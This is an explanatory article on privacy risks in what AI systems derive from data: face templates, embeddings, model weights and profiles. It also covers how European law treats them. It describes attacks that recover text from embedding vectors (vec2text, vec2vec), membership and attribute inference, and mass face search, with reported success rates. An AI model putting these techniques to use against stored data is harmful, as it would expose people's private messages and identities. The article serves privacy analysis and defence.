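# Safety and Privacy Controls on What AI Systems Derive from Data

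## From source data to embeddings, templates, profiles and models

Most AI systems convert a photograph or message into numbers before working on it, and they often keep the numbers. Source data is the original input, such as a photograph, message, recording or log entry. A derived artifact is anything a system computes from source data and then keeps or uses, such as a list of numbers that describes a face, a summary of someone's habits, or the internal settings of a trained model. Many privacy controls act when an organisation collects source data or deletes the stored original. Regulators and researchers disagree about how far those controls apply to derived artifacts, and about whether the artifacts need their own controls.

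### From a photo library to a named album

Apple has published a technical account of how its Photos app, as of iOS 15, finds people in a user's photo library. A neural network marks boxes around faces and upper bodies in each full image. The app passes the cropped pictures to two more networks, one for faces and one for bodies, and each returns a list of numbers for each crop. Crops of the same person produce similar lists, so the app can sort the crops into clusters.

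The app does this in two passes, typically overnight while the phone charges. The first joins only very close matches, because the app never undoes a join. This pass also compares upper bodies, but only within what Apple calls a moment, a set of pictures from about the same time and place, since people change their clothes. The second pass uses faces alone and merges clusters across moments. When Maria types "Daniel" under one of the resulting clusters, that cluster becomes a named album and the app matches new photographs against it, all without Daniel taking part in any step.

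Here, "close together" means having a high cosine similarity. A simplified network might return only three numbers per face, where real ones return many more. It could give (0.8, 0.6, 0) for Daniel at the beach, (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) for Daniel at a party, and (0, −0.6, 0.8) for a stranger. Each list is a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in space, and these three arrows all have length 1. To find the cosine similarity of two such arrows, the software multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. The sum is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

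- Daniel at the beach and Daniel at the party: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.64 + 0 × 0.48 = 0.864, an angle of about 30 degrees.
- Daniel at the beach and the stranger: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.36, an angle of about 111 degrees.

With a threshold of 0.7, for example, the software would group the two pictures of Daniel and leave out the stranger. The grouping depends on the angle between the arrows, and none of the three numbers has to represent a feature we could name, such as the width of a nose.

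Training produces this arrangement. Apple's engineers gave each person in their training set an anchor, a vector at the centre of that person's faces, and adjusted the network so that each face landed near its own anchor and far from everyone else's. The network's ability to recognise Daniel therefore comes from training on other people's faces, including those of participants Apple reached through paid crowd-sourcing.

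### The kinds of derived artifact

The lists of numbers in Maria's phone are embeddings. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that places an input near others of similar meaning or appearance, and systems compute them for words and documents as well as for faces. In *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an expert report for the Council of Europe, Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025) explain that words from similar contexts get similar embeddings, so a person's name can become associated with whatever often appears near it. The operator of a search or grouping service usually holds the embeddings and decides how long to keep them. Under Google's *Face Groups retention policy*, deleting a photo also deletes any face model derived specifically from it, and all face models are deleted after two years of inactivity. These deletions are a design choice, because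 an embedding works just as well without its source. Researchers have also reconstructed text from text embeddings alone.

A biometric template is an embedding or code computed from a face, voice, iris or fingerprint so that a system can match it to a person. A face template is often called a faceprint. Phones, cloud services, employers and border agencies hold templates. According to Apple's *Photos & Privacy*, faces are analyzed on the device, though a name that the user adds appears with the face on all of that user's iCloud devices. The parties to a lawsuit over the Photos app dispute whether Apple possesses templates stored on its customers' phones. A face template can stay useful for years after the photograph is gone, because a face changes slowly and people can't replace it as they would a password.

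A profile is a stored set of attributes, scores or summaries about one person, including ones the person never stated. The operator of a service usually holds it, although Apple's app builds something close to a profile on the phone itself, a "knowledge graph" of important groups of people, frequent places and past trips. Google's *Label your face group* explains that a user who labels a face group "me" can see where they were at different times in their life from the locations of photos that show them. Maria's album holds the same kind of record about Daniel for the days on which she photographed him. A profile can remain after its source data is deleted. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users that the company stores saved memories separately from chat history, so a user who wants the information gone has to delete both the chat and any memory made from it.

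Weights are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Large language models have billions of them. The developer holds the weights, and so does anyone who downloads a copy if the developer publishes them. Deleting a training photograph does not change the weights, so anything the model learned from it remains until someone retrains the model or destroys every copy.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes what a larger model does. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the larger model's weights unchanged and trains a correction to them. One layer of a model might hold a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can write the correction as the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which hold 65,536 numbers in total. Maria could train an adapter for an image generator on her forty photographs of Daniel. Anyone she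 sent the file to could then make new pictures of him, even if she had deleted the photographs.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it handles one input. Most disappear as soon as the model has answered, but OpenAI caches one type, called key-value states, so that its models need not process the same opening of a prompt twice. The cache holds these numbers, not the text. For recent models, OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes by default, or 12 hours if the customer pays for it, and may keep them longer.

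A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that represents something, such as a person or an attribute. Barberá and Popa-Fabre describe one in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet that activates on text about Margaret Thatcher, including mentions of Downing Street and her age at death. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from activations. A feature lasts as long as the weights do. Finding it requires access to the model's internals, so usually only the developer or someone who has downloaded the weights can do it.

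### Three ways to extract information from an artifact

Inversion means reconstructing source data, or something close to it, from a derived artifact, for example by turning a face embedding back into a recognisable portrait. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the data used to make an artifact. Attribute inference means deducing a fact about a person that the source data did not state.

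The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses the last term more narrowly, for an attacker who already knows some facts about a training record and extracts a sensitive one. NIST also notes that inverting an image classifier yields pictures that resemble the training images, not the images themselves. Membership inference can reveal a person's diagnosis if the training data came from patients with a rare disease. In a simple and effective version, the attacker measures the model's error on a record and guesses "member" if the error falls below a threshold, because training reduces a model's error on the examples it uses.

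### Controls on the source

Organisations usually control source data by asking for consent at collection, collecting no more than they need (minimisation), filtering out what they should not have, and deleting what they no longer need. US law applies these controls sector by sector. Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig describe the federal children's privacy rule, which requires online services to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, and to delete that information once it has served its purpose.

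*Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) contains the most recent list of controls for AI training in Europe. It is a draft for public consultation from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, and it covers private organisations that scrape the web for training data. The EDPB suggests that, before collecting data, these organisations consider synthetic data, define precise criteria, and exclude websites that clearly object to scraping or structurally contain certain types of data. After collection, they can filter the data again and anonymise or pseudonymise what remains.

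All of this assumes that controlling the input also controls everything made from it. This is sometimes true. If Maria never photographs Daniel, her phone has no embedding of him, and if she deletes a picture from Google Photos, its face model is deleted too. The assumption is weaker when an artifact draws on many sources. Apple's app represents each first-pass cluster by a running average of its embeddings, and an average over forty pictures is not derived from any one of them alone.

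It can also fail because a company breaks its promises. Everalbum's photo storage app, Ever, grouped pictures by face much as Maria's phone does. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the company switched face recognition on by default in 2017. It later told users that by turning the feature on they confirmed "the approval of everyone featured" in their photos, which people like Daniel never gave. It combined millions of facial images from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. Until at least October 2019, it also kept the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts.

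Besides photographs, the FTC's 2021 order required Everalbum to delete the models it had developed with users' pictures and the face embeddings of users who had not consented. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* reproduces the order's definition of a face embedding, which includes any data derived even partly from an image of a person's face. Requiring the deletion of models was a change of policy. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes a statement in which Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the FTC had previously let violators keep algorithms built on "ill-gotten data".

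### Three positions on where control should act

One position is that controls should apply to source data. People can read source data, so they can see that a photograph shows a child or that a file lists diagnoses, which nobody can see in a column of numbers. Data kept out of the system also needs no tracking later. However, harmless-looking inputs can yield sensitive results. Solove (2024) argues in *Data Is What Data Does* that machine learning can infer sensitive information from most nonsensitive data. If so, sorting inputs by type will not separate the safe ones from the dangerous ones.

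Others would control the derived artifact itself, as the FTC did with Everalbum. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that people's rights to access, correct and erase their data extend to information embedded in a language model. Barberá and Popa-Fabre call it a "misconception" that privacy problems arise only in the training data. The practical objection is that someone has to work out whom an artifact describes and then change it without breaking it.

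The remaining position is to control only outputs and uses. The Hamburg data protection authority took this position on existing models in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). It argued that a language model stores no personal data, which EU law defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In its view, the model does not contain the name "Mia Müller", only fragments such as "Mü" and "ller" and the statistical relations between them, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. The authority held that training must still comply with the law, but that a breach during training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

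The EDPB rejected this claim as a general rule a few months later. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* reports that the board concluded that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" and called for case-by-case assessment. Solove supports a focus on use for a different reason. He argues that the law should follow harm and risk rather than the nature of the data, though he would count collection and transfer as sources of risk too. Controlling outputs also depends on having someone able to do it, and the original operator no longer can once a template has leaked or a stranger has downloaded the weights.

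### Four questions to put to every artifact

Which position fits may well differ from one artifact to the next. Four questions help to tell.

1. What can someone recover from it? The answer depends on what the attacker holds. A person who can only send queries to a model has less to work with than one who has its weights.

2. Whom does it concern? Maria holds the album, but it is about Daniel, and the network that built it depends on people whom neither of them has met. The answer can also change with the holder. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, explains that under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use. Genomic data complicates this further, because a relative's genetic information can help to identify someone in a dataset.

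3. Would control of the source have prevented the harm? Barberá and Popa-Fabre recount the case of a German journalist who had reported on criminal trials, and whom a chatbot then linked to the crimes themselves. Leaving the articles out of the training data might have prevented this. But a filter that looked for false or private material would have had little reason to remove them.

4. What would control on the artifact cost? Turning off Google's face grouping costs a user some convenience, whereas Everalbum lost its models. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a computation releases, tends to cost accuracy. In its basic form it allows one person's record to make any result at most e^ε times as likely, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. NIST reports that organisations often choose large values to keep their results useful: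 the 2020 US census release used an ε of 19.61, which corresponds to a factor of more than 300 million.

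## How a derived artifact can do harm that its source does not

Everything in Daniel's face template comes from Maria's photographs and from a network that Apple trained on other people. It would seem to follow that the template can reveal nothing about him that the photographs did not. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, supports this view. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let X be a photograph, Y a fact about the person in it, and t any computation on the photograph. Then:

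I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

No computation on a photograph alone can add information about the person in it. Blurring the photograph removes some of that information, while converting it to a reversible file format keeps all of it. By this measure, a template computed from the photograph is never more revealing than the photograph itself, so a control that deals with the photograph also covers the worst case.

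Derived artifacts can do harm that their sources do not, partly because many of them, like Maria's album, draw on more than one source. The inequality still holds for the whole collection of sources, but the collection can reveal more than any of its parts. Combining sources does not explain why a template made from one photograph, with nothing added, is also a concern.

### Information that an observer can use

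The theorem assumes an observer who can carry out any computation, however long it takes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) drop that assumption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In their example, an eavesdropper with unlimited time could decrypt a message, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same mutual information about the sender's plans. But the encrypted version is close to worthless to any real reader. Decrypting the message therefore makes it useful without adding any mutual information.

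To capture this, Xu and colleagues first fix a set V of prediction methods that the observer is able to run. They then find the smallest average error that any method in V can achieve when predicting Y, once without seeing X and once after seeing it. The error on each case is the negative logarithm of the probability that the method gave to the true answer. Usable information is the difference between the two:

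I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose half the pictures in a collection show Daniel, and the observer can only do simple arithmetic. On raw pixels, that arithmetic may do no better than a coin toss, so the error is 1 bit with or without the picture and the usable information is zero. On embeddings, the same arithmetic might produce predictions with 90% confidence that are right nine times in ten. The error falls to 0.47 bits, so the embeddings hold 0.53 bits of usable information. If V, the set of functions available to the observer, contains every possible function, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality applies again.

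An average can hide one badly exposed person. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) defines a version of the measure for individual cases, which can be negative when the input misleads the model. The theory is still developing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats the conflict between the inequality and practice as one of three apparent paradoxes, and proposes another measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

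Searching for a face can be much faster with templates than with the photographs they were derived from. Suppose someone has one picture of Daniel and wants to find him among a million photographs, each showing one face. A person comparing them by eye at 10 seconds each would need 10 million seconds, or about 116 days without a break. If each face is stored as a template of 512 numbers, each comparison takes 512 multiplications, and the whole search takes about half a billion. An ordinary laptop can do that in under a second, and the million templates take up about 2 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

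Sorting the whole collection by person means comparing about 500 billion pairs. One viewer would need about 158,000 years to do this by eye, while a computer doing ten billion multiplications a second could compare the templates in about seven hours. Anyone with the photographs could always have picked Daniel out of the crowd at a demonstration, but few people would have spent four months doing it. The template makes the search fast enough to run on everyone.

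Deleting templates also has limited effect, because someone who still has the photographs and a face network can make the templates again. At a hundredth of a second per picture, a million would take less than three hours. Deletion protects Daniel mainly from people who lack the network, or who would otherwise obtain the templates without the photographs.

### Attributes that nobody asked for

A face template contains information its maker wanted, but models also learn to recognise things outside their task. Song and Shmatikov (2019) showed this in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* and called it overlearning. They trained small networks on simple tasks and took the numbers from the last layer before the output. They then trained a second model, the attacker, to predict something outside the original task from those numbers alone.

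| What the model learned to predict | What the attacker inferred | Guessing the commonest answer | Using the internal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Which of 500 people | 1.42% | 33.65% |
| Gender, from a face (another dataset) | Race | 42.52% | 62.18% |
| Age group, from a tweet | Which of 151 authors | 6.93% | 38.46% |
| Indoors or outdoors, from a picture | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 1.37% | 31.03% |
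| Mortality risk, from medical records without age | Age, in nine bands | 16.00% | 32.52% |

The attacker could run the network on its own labelled examples, half as many as in the training set. To identify people, it needed other labelled pictures of the same 500 individuals. The first row therefore shows how well the attacker could recognize known candidates, not whether it could name a stranger. Even so, a service that receives only the internal numbers of a "gender classifier" may be able to work out who is in the picture. Some privacy designs send such numbers from a phone to the cloud instead of the photograph.

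Correlation between gender and race does not explain the result for race, because the two were almost unrelated in that dataset, at 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, and the attacker still inferred race in new pictures about 61% to 62% of the time, almost as often as before. The network developed this ability without examples of racial differences, so filtering the source data would not have removed it. Song and Shmatikov found that the early layers of a network learned much the same features whether it was trained to recognize gender or identity, and they suspect that varied data leads networks to learn general features.

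An operator could try to train the network to remove the unwanted attribute from the numbers. Song and Shmatikov tested two such "censoring" methods. Training the network against a simulated attacker reduced identification only from 33.65% to 30.23%. The other method, which penalises the information that the numbers carry about the input and the attribute, reduced it to 10.61% and lowered accuracy on gender by about one percentage point. An attack that learned to convert censored numbers into something like uncensored ones raised the identification rates to about 40% and 16% respectively.

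Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot suppress overlearning, but their results are mixed. The second method reduced the attacker's accuracy at identifying the kind of scene to 2.29%, close to guessing, and the further attack recovered less than one percentage point. But when the task was recognising people, the same method cut the model's own accuracy from 77% to 30%. Both methods also need a list of the attributes to hide and training examples of each, so they do not protect attributes that nobody listed.

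Tests of such methods can easily overstate how much they protect. Earlier researchers had reported stronger protection from censoring, but they had tested it with logistic regression, a weaker attacker than Song and Shmatikov used. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that internal numbers can hold a lot of information about an attribute in a form so tangled that a simple model can use little of it. A better probe may therefore find information that a simple one misses.

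People can also repurpose the network. Using labelled data equal to 4% of the original training set, Song and Shmatikov turned the gender classifier into an identity classifier. It beat a model trained from scratch on the same small set by 15 percentage points. The tweet model gave similar gains, but the medical model gave no consistent advantage. Erasing the original faces would not have prevented this. Song and Shmatikov argue that developers cannot ask people to consent to everything a model might learn, because nobody can list it. They want regulators to focus on how people apply models.

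### Differential privacy and its post-processing theorem

Differential privacy needs no list of sensitive attributes, because it limits the influence of a person's data as a whole. A randomised computation M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and for any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

For example, a survey might ask people whether they have an illness. Each person uses a random number generator to give the true answer with probability 73% and the opposite answer with probability 27%. Someone who has the illness is therefore 2.7 times as likely to answer "yes" as someone who does not. Since 2.7 is about e¹, ε is about 1. A single answer is weak evidence of whether that person is ill, but the researcher can still estimate how common the illness is because the rate of false answers is known.

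By the post-processing theorem, any result g(M(D)) computed from the protected result M(D) without going back to the data is also differentially private, with the same ε. When g is not random, the proof is short. g(M(D)) falls in S exactly when M(D) falls in the set of results that g sends into S, and the definition of differential privacy already covers every set of results M can produce.

Differential privacy's post-processing theorem resembles the data processing inequality, but it also resolves the puzzle about computational effort, because its limit holds for an observer with any amount of computing power and for attacks that nobody has invented yet. If developers train a model's weights with differential privacy, the same guarantee for the people in the training data covers every copy, compressed version and output computed from those weights.

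Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that Daniel's record was in a training set, which is odds of 1 to 99. At an ε of 1, studying the model can multiply those odds by at most 2.72, so the attacker's belief can rise to 2.72 / (2.72 + 99), or about 2.7%. A belief of 50% can rise to 73%. At an ε of 19.61, the value used for the 2020 US census release, the same formula allows a 1% belief to rise above 99.999%. The bound then no longer rules out a successful attack, though it doesn't show that an attack would succeed.

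The theorem covers only what people compute from the protected result. If the developer goes back to the raw data for a second release at an ε of 1, the combined ε is 2, and the 1% belief can rise to 6.9%. The guarantee also depends on the unit of protection. An ε of 1 for each photograph becomes an ε of 40 for a man who appears in forty photographs, which gives him almost no protection.

Differential privacy works for statistics and weights, which many people's data shape together, but it works badly for templates and most profiles, because their purpose is to tell people apart. Training a face network with it would protect the people in the training data, but not Daniel when Maria's phone runs the finished network on his picture, because that picture is a new input. To protect his template at an ε of 1, the phone would have to be almost as likely to produce any given template for a stranger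 as for him, and it could then no longer recognise him.

### The European test for anonymous data

European regulators now use a similar comparison to decide what the law covers. Anonymous data falls outside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026, contain three criteria for recognising it:

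- No Record Isolation: the data contains no combination of attributes that is unique to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record with information about the same person held elsewhere. Answers to an opinion survey would probably pass if they came without demographic details.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data.

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous, while data that fails one needs further analysis and may still be anonymous. A file of face templates would normally fail the first criterion because each template is practically unique.

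The third criterion deals most directly with derived information. In one of the board's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report states that there are six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000. Neither document contains an individual salary, but anyone with both can subtract to learn that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. In another example, location tracks without names show where a phone spends its nights and working hours, which reveals its owner's home and workplace.

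An inference is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests. It must also rely on the data under test and not be available from general knowledge or data about the population. The EDPB prefers that organisations trace how someone reached the inference. Where that is impossible, for example because an automated system is opaque, they can compare two versions of the artifact, one made from the full dataset and one without the person's records. An inference that works only with the first version relies on that person's data, while one that works equally well with both comes from data about the population.

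Differential privacy compares the same two datasets, but it sets a numerical limit on the difference in advance, for every person and every possible result. The EDPB's test examines one inference about one person after the fact, and the draft sets no numerical threshold. The test could also be expensive for a large model, which would have to be trained again without that person's data. If the organisation has already deleted the source data, it can instead show that the inference could have come from general knowledge. The EDPB's earlier Opinion 28/2024 deals specifically with AI models.

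Inferences from population patterns pass this test even when they do harm. The EDPB gives the example of a bank whose anonymised loan records show that people with a certain combination of attributes often fail to repay. The bank applies the pattern to a new applicant, who is not in the records, and rates her a high risk. Suppose the records cover 10,000 borrowers with those attributes, of whom 3,000 defaulted. Removing one defaulter would lower the default rate only from 30% to 29.99%. The bank would treat the applicant the same way with or without any one borrower's record. Differential privacy permits this inference for the same reason. It protects people from the use of their own data, and the bank's prediction barely depends on any one person's data.

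The test is a sound way to decide whom the dataset describes. The EDPB gives the example "Green is a popular colour", and a rule that made this personal data about everyone who likes green would be unworkable. The applicant also keeps some protection, because the bank's rating of her is itself personal data. But the GDPR does not restrict the anonymous dataset behind the rating. The bank can keep it indefinitely and sell it to other lenders, and the applicant cannot have it erased or corrected. Former borrowers cannot protect her either, since the pattern survives the withdrawal of any one of them. Because controls on source data and tests for anonymity both fail here, the remaining option is to regulate the lending decision, as those who favour regulating by harm and use propose.

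### Whose ability to identify counts

Usable information depends on the observer, and so does the legal test of "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. The EDPB's draft tells organisations to judge those means by cost, time, available technology and access to other data. Its treatment of encryption closely follows the example from information theory. Encryption alone does not make data anonymous, because someone may realistically be able to decrypt it. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification further, and it recommends periodic reassessment because data that was once anonymous can become personal again.

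In EDPS v SRB (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered whose means of identifying people count. The case arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular Español in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and passed them to a third party. The comments were pseudonymised, with codes replacing names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told people about the recipient. A lower court annulled that finding, and the Court of Justice overturned the annulment on 4 September 2025.

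Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) reports that personal opinions relate to the people who hold them, and that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for a recipient who cannot tell whose it is. But this does not excuse the organisation that collected the data. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the duty to tell people about recipients depends on the collector's viewpoint at the time of collection. The SRB knew who the commenters were, so it had to tell them about the recipients.

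Under the EDPB's draft, whether data counts as personal can depend on who holds it. If a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute, their status for the institute depends on whether the institute itself can identify the patients. If a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on its behalf, their status for both depends on whether the retailer can identify the customers. An organisation also cannot rely on its own inability to identify people if it is likely to pass the data to someone who could.

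In all of these cases, a person counts as identified if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes different treatment possible, even without a name. For example, an advertising company identifies returning visitors when it recognises them by their browser settings. By that standard, a company that uses face templates to recognise returning customers is processing personal data, even if it never learns who they are.

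The European Commission proposed making the definition of personal data depend on the holder's perspective. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law dated 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). As White describes it in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data would not necessarily have counted as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. Such a rule could take many embeddings and pseudonymised profiles outside the GDPR for the companies that receive them.

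Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues for narrowing the law, saying that data protection authorities have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". It predicts that they will read any new exemption narrowly unless the institutions themselves change. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the new definition of personal data. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they argued that a definition should state what personal data is, not what it is not. They also objected to letting the Commission decide by implementing act when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

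Member states had opposed the redefinition since February 2026, and their compromise text of 21 May left it out. A draft of 3 September brought part of the idea back. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reported that under this draft, pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual, but the general definition would stay the same.

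The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. A new Article 29a would move the wording on "means reasonably likely to be used" from the GDPR's introductory recitals into its binding text. It would also direct the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation can effectively stop others from identifying people.

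Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions can negotiate a final text with the Commission only after that. Until they agree, a company that receives embeddings without names has to work out from the SRB judgment whether the embeddings are personal data in its hands, with only draft guidelines to help.

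## What text embeddings reveal

Whether embeddings without names count as personal data depends partly on what their holder could recover from them. Researchers can test how much text is recoverable by embedding a set of sentences, giving an attack program only the resulting vectors, and counting how many sentences it reconstructs.

### Why companies keep the vectors

A company that wants to search its documents by meaning first uses an embedding model to convert each one into a vector. When a customer asks about "getting my money back", the system embeds the question and looks for the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it, which might belong to a page headed "Refunds". The company keeps the vectors so that it does not have to embed every document again for each search. Vector databases such as Pinecone, Weaviate and Chroma store and compare them, often on a cloud provider's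 machines. Demand for these databases has grown with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant passages and gives them to a language model before it answers.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a common assumption that embeddings keep a text's meaning but discard its wording, so nobody can reconstruct the original text. If so, a company could send an outside provider only the vectors, or delete its customers' messages after embedding them and say that it had minimised its data. The assumption is plausible because a vector is unreadable and has the same length whether it came from three words or three hundred.

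But even a short vector has plenty of room to record the exact wording of a short passage. At 32 bits each, 768 numbers take up 24,576 bits. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, any passage of 32 tokens fits into about 480 bits. Only experiments can show whether embedding models use the room this way.

### Guess, compare, correct

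Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, the method behind much of the later work, in 2023. Suppose Maria writes "Daniel sees the heart specialist on Friday" and an attacker obtains only the sentence's vector, e. The attacker cannot read e, but can guess the sentence, embed the guess, and check how close the resulting vector is to e.

1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and vectors turns e into a first guess, perhaps "Daniel has a doctor's appointment this week".
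2. The attacker embeds the guess, which gives a second vector, ê, and computes the difference e − ê.
3. Another language model, the corrector, takes e, ê, e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the guesses stop getting closer to e.

Most of the accuracy comes from the corrections. Seputis, Li and colleagues (*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, 2025) reran the original experiments with the published attack models, using 32-token passages embedded by GTR-base, an openly available model. None of the first guesses matched the original passage exactly. After 50 rounds of correction, 59% did, and this rose to 94% when the program also carried several candidate sentences forward at each round. Morris and colleagues had reported 92% for the same setting. The setting favoured the attack because the attack model had trained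 on passages of the same length from the same collection.

### Tests on commercial models

Elaasar and Lopes trained the attack against GTR-base, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They had no access to the internals of the two commercial models and only sent in text and collected the vectors, as any customer can. Training against OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

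They then tried to recover 800 texts in each of five categories, with up to five rounds of correction. Every text was 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of "What are the early symptoms of type 2 diabetes in a young adult?" The table gives the percentage they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

| Type of text | GTR-base | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
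| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

With OpenAI's model, the attack recovered about 379 of the 800 health-related texts word for word. An attacker can also tell which reconstructions to trust, because an exact one produces the same vector as the target.

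The health figure comes from prompts containing words such as "symptom" or "hospital", not from patient records. Many of these prompts may follow stock patterns that a language model could partly guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack without the real vectors, so it is unclear how much of the result came from guessing. They also trained each attack only once, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

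More importantly for privacy, they did not measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details. A reconstruction with one wrong word might name the wrong disease and reveal little, while a garbled one that kept a patient's name and diagnosis would reveal a lot.

These results do not set an upper limit on recovery either. The attack recovered 11.1% of general instructions from GTR-base, while Seputis and colleagues reached 94% on the same model. They allowed 50 rounds instead of five, kept several candidates at each round, and used an attack model trained on the same kind of passage.

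### When the attacker does not know the model

These attacks require the attacker to embed guesses with the same model that produced the stolen vectors, so a company might hope to protect its database by keeping its choice of model secret. Vectors from different models often can't be compared directly. If GTR-base and IBM's Granite model embed the same sentence, the two vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about zero.

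*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way around this. Models use different coordinates, but they arrange texts in similar ways. If one places complaints about invoices near complaints about deliveries and far from recipes, another probably does too. The paper's method, vec2vec, trains a network to translate vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one, without needing any text that both models have embedded. The network is trained to make the translated vectors resemble the known model's own, to preserve the distances between them, and to return each vector to where it started when it is translated back.

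To test the translations, Jha and colleagues checked whether each translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates. Across pairs of five text models, it was closest 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair. They then used an existing inversion tool to reconstruct text from the translated vectors of 50 internal emails from Enron, the defunct energy company, and had GPT-4o judge whether each reconstruction revealed information about the original. For the best pair of models, GPT-4o judged that 80% of the email reconstructions did, as did 67% of tweet reconstructions in a separate test.

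The reconstructions were much rougher than those of vec2text. A request to approve an expense report was reconstructed as a garbled line about an upcoming expense statement. Other reconstructions contained people's names, company names, dates, financial information and lunch orders.

For hospital records, Jha and colleagues tried to infer diseases instead of reconstructing the text. They compared each translated vector with the vectors of 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if a correct description was among the ten closest. When the two models were built on different underlying networks, they succeeded for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation. When both models were built on the same network, BERT, the untranslated vectors worked better in every case, with success rates of up to 98%, so an attacker who has a model from the same family may not need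 a translator.

Jha and colleagues trained the translator on a million of the unknown model's vectors, made from ordinary questions and Wikipedia text, before applying it to the emails. An attacker with only the 50 email vectors could not have trained it. For one pair of models, the translator found the correct match 81% of the time after training on 50,000 vectors from the unknown model, but only 1% of the time after training on 10,000.

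A later method needs far less computing. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) groups each model's vectors into clusters and pairs up the clusters by comparing the similarities among them. It then calculates the rotation that best lines up the two sets of vectors, and refines it. This takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor. After training on about 26,000 vectors from each model, mini-vec2vec matched 96% to 100% of vectors correctly. However, Dar drew both sets from the same collection of text and measured only the matching of vectors, not the recovery of text.

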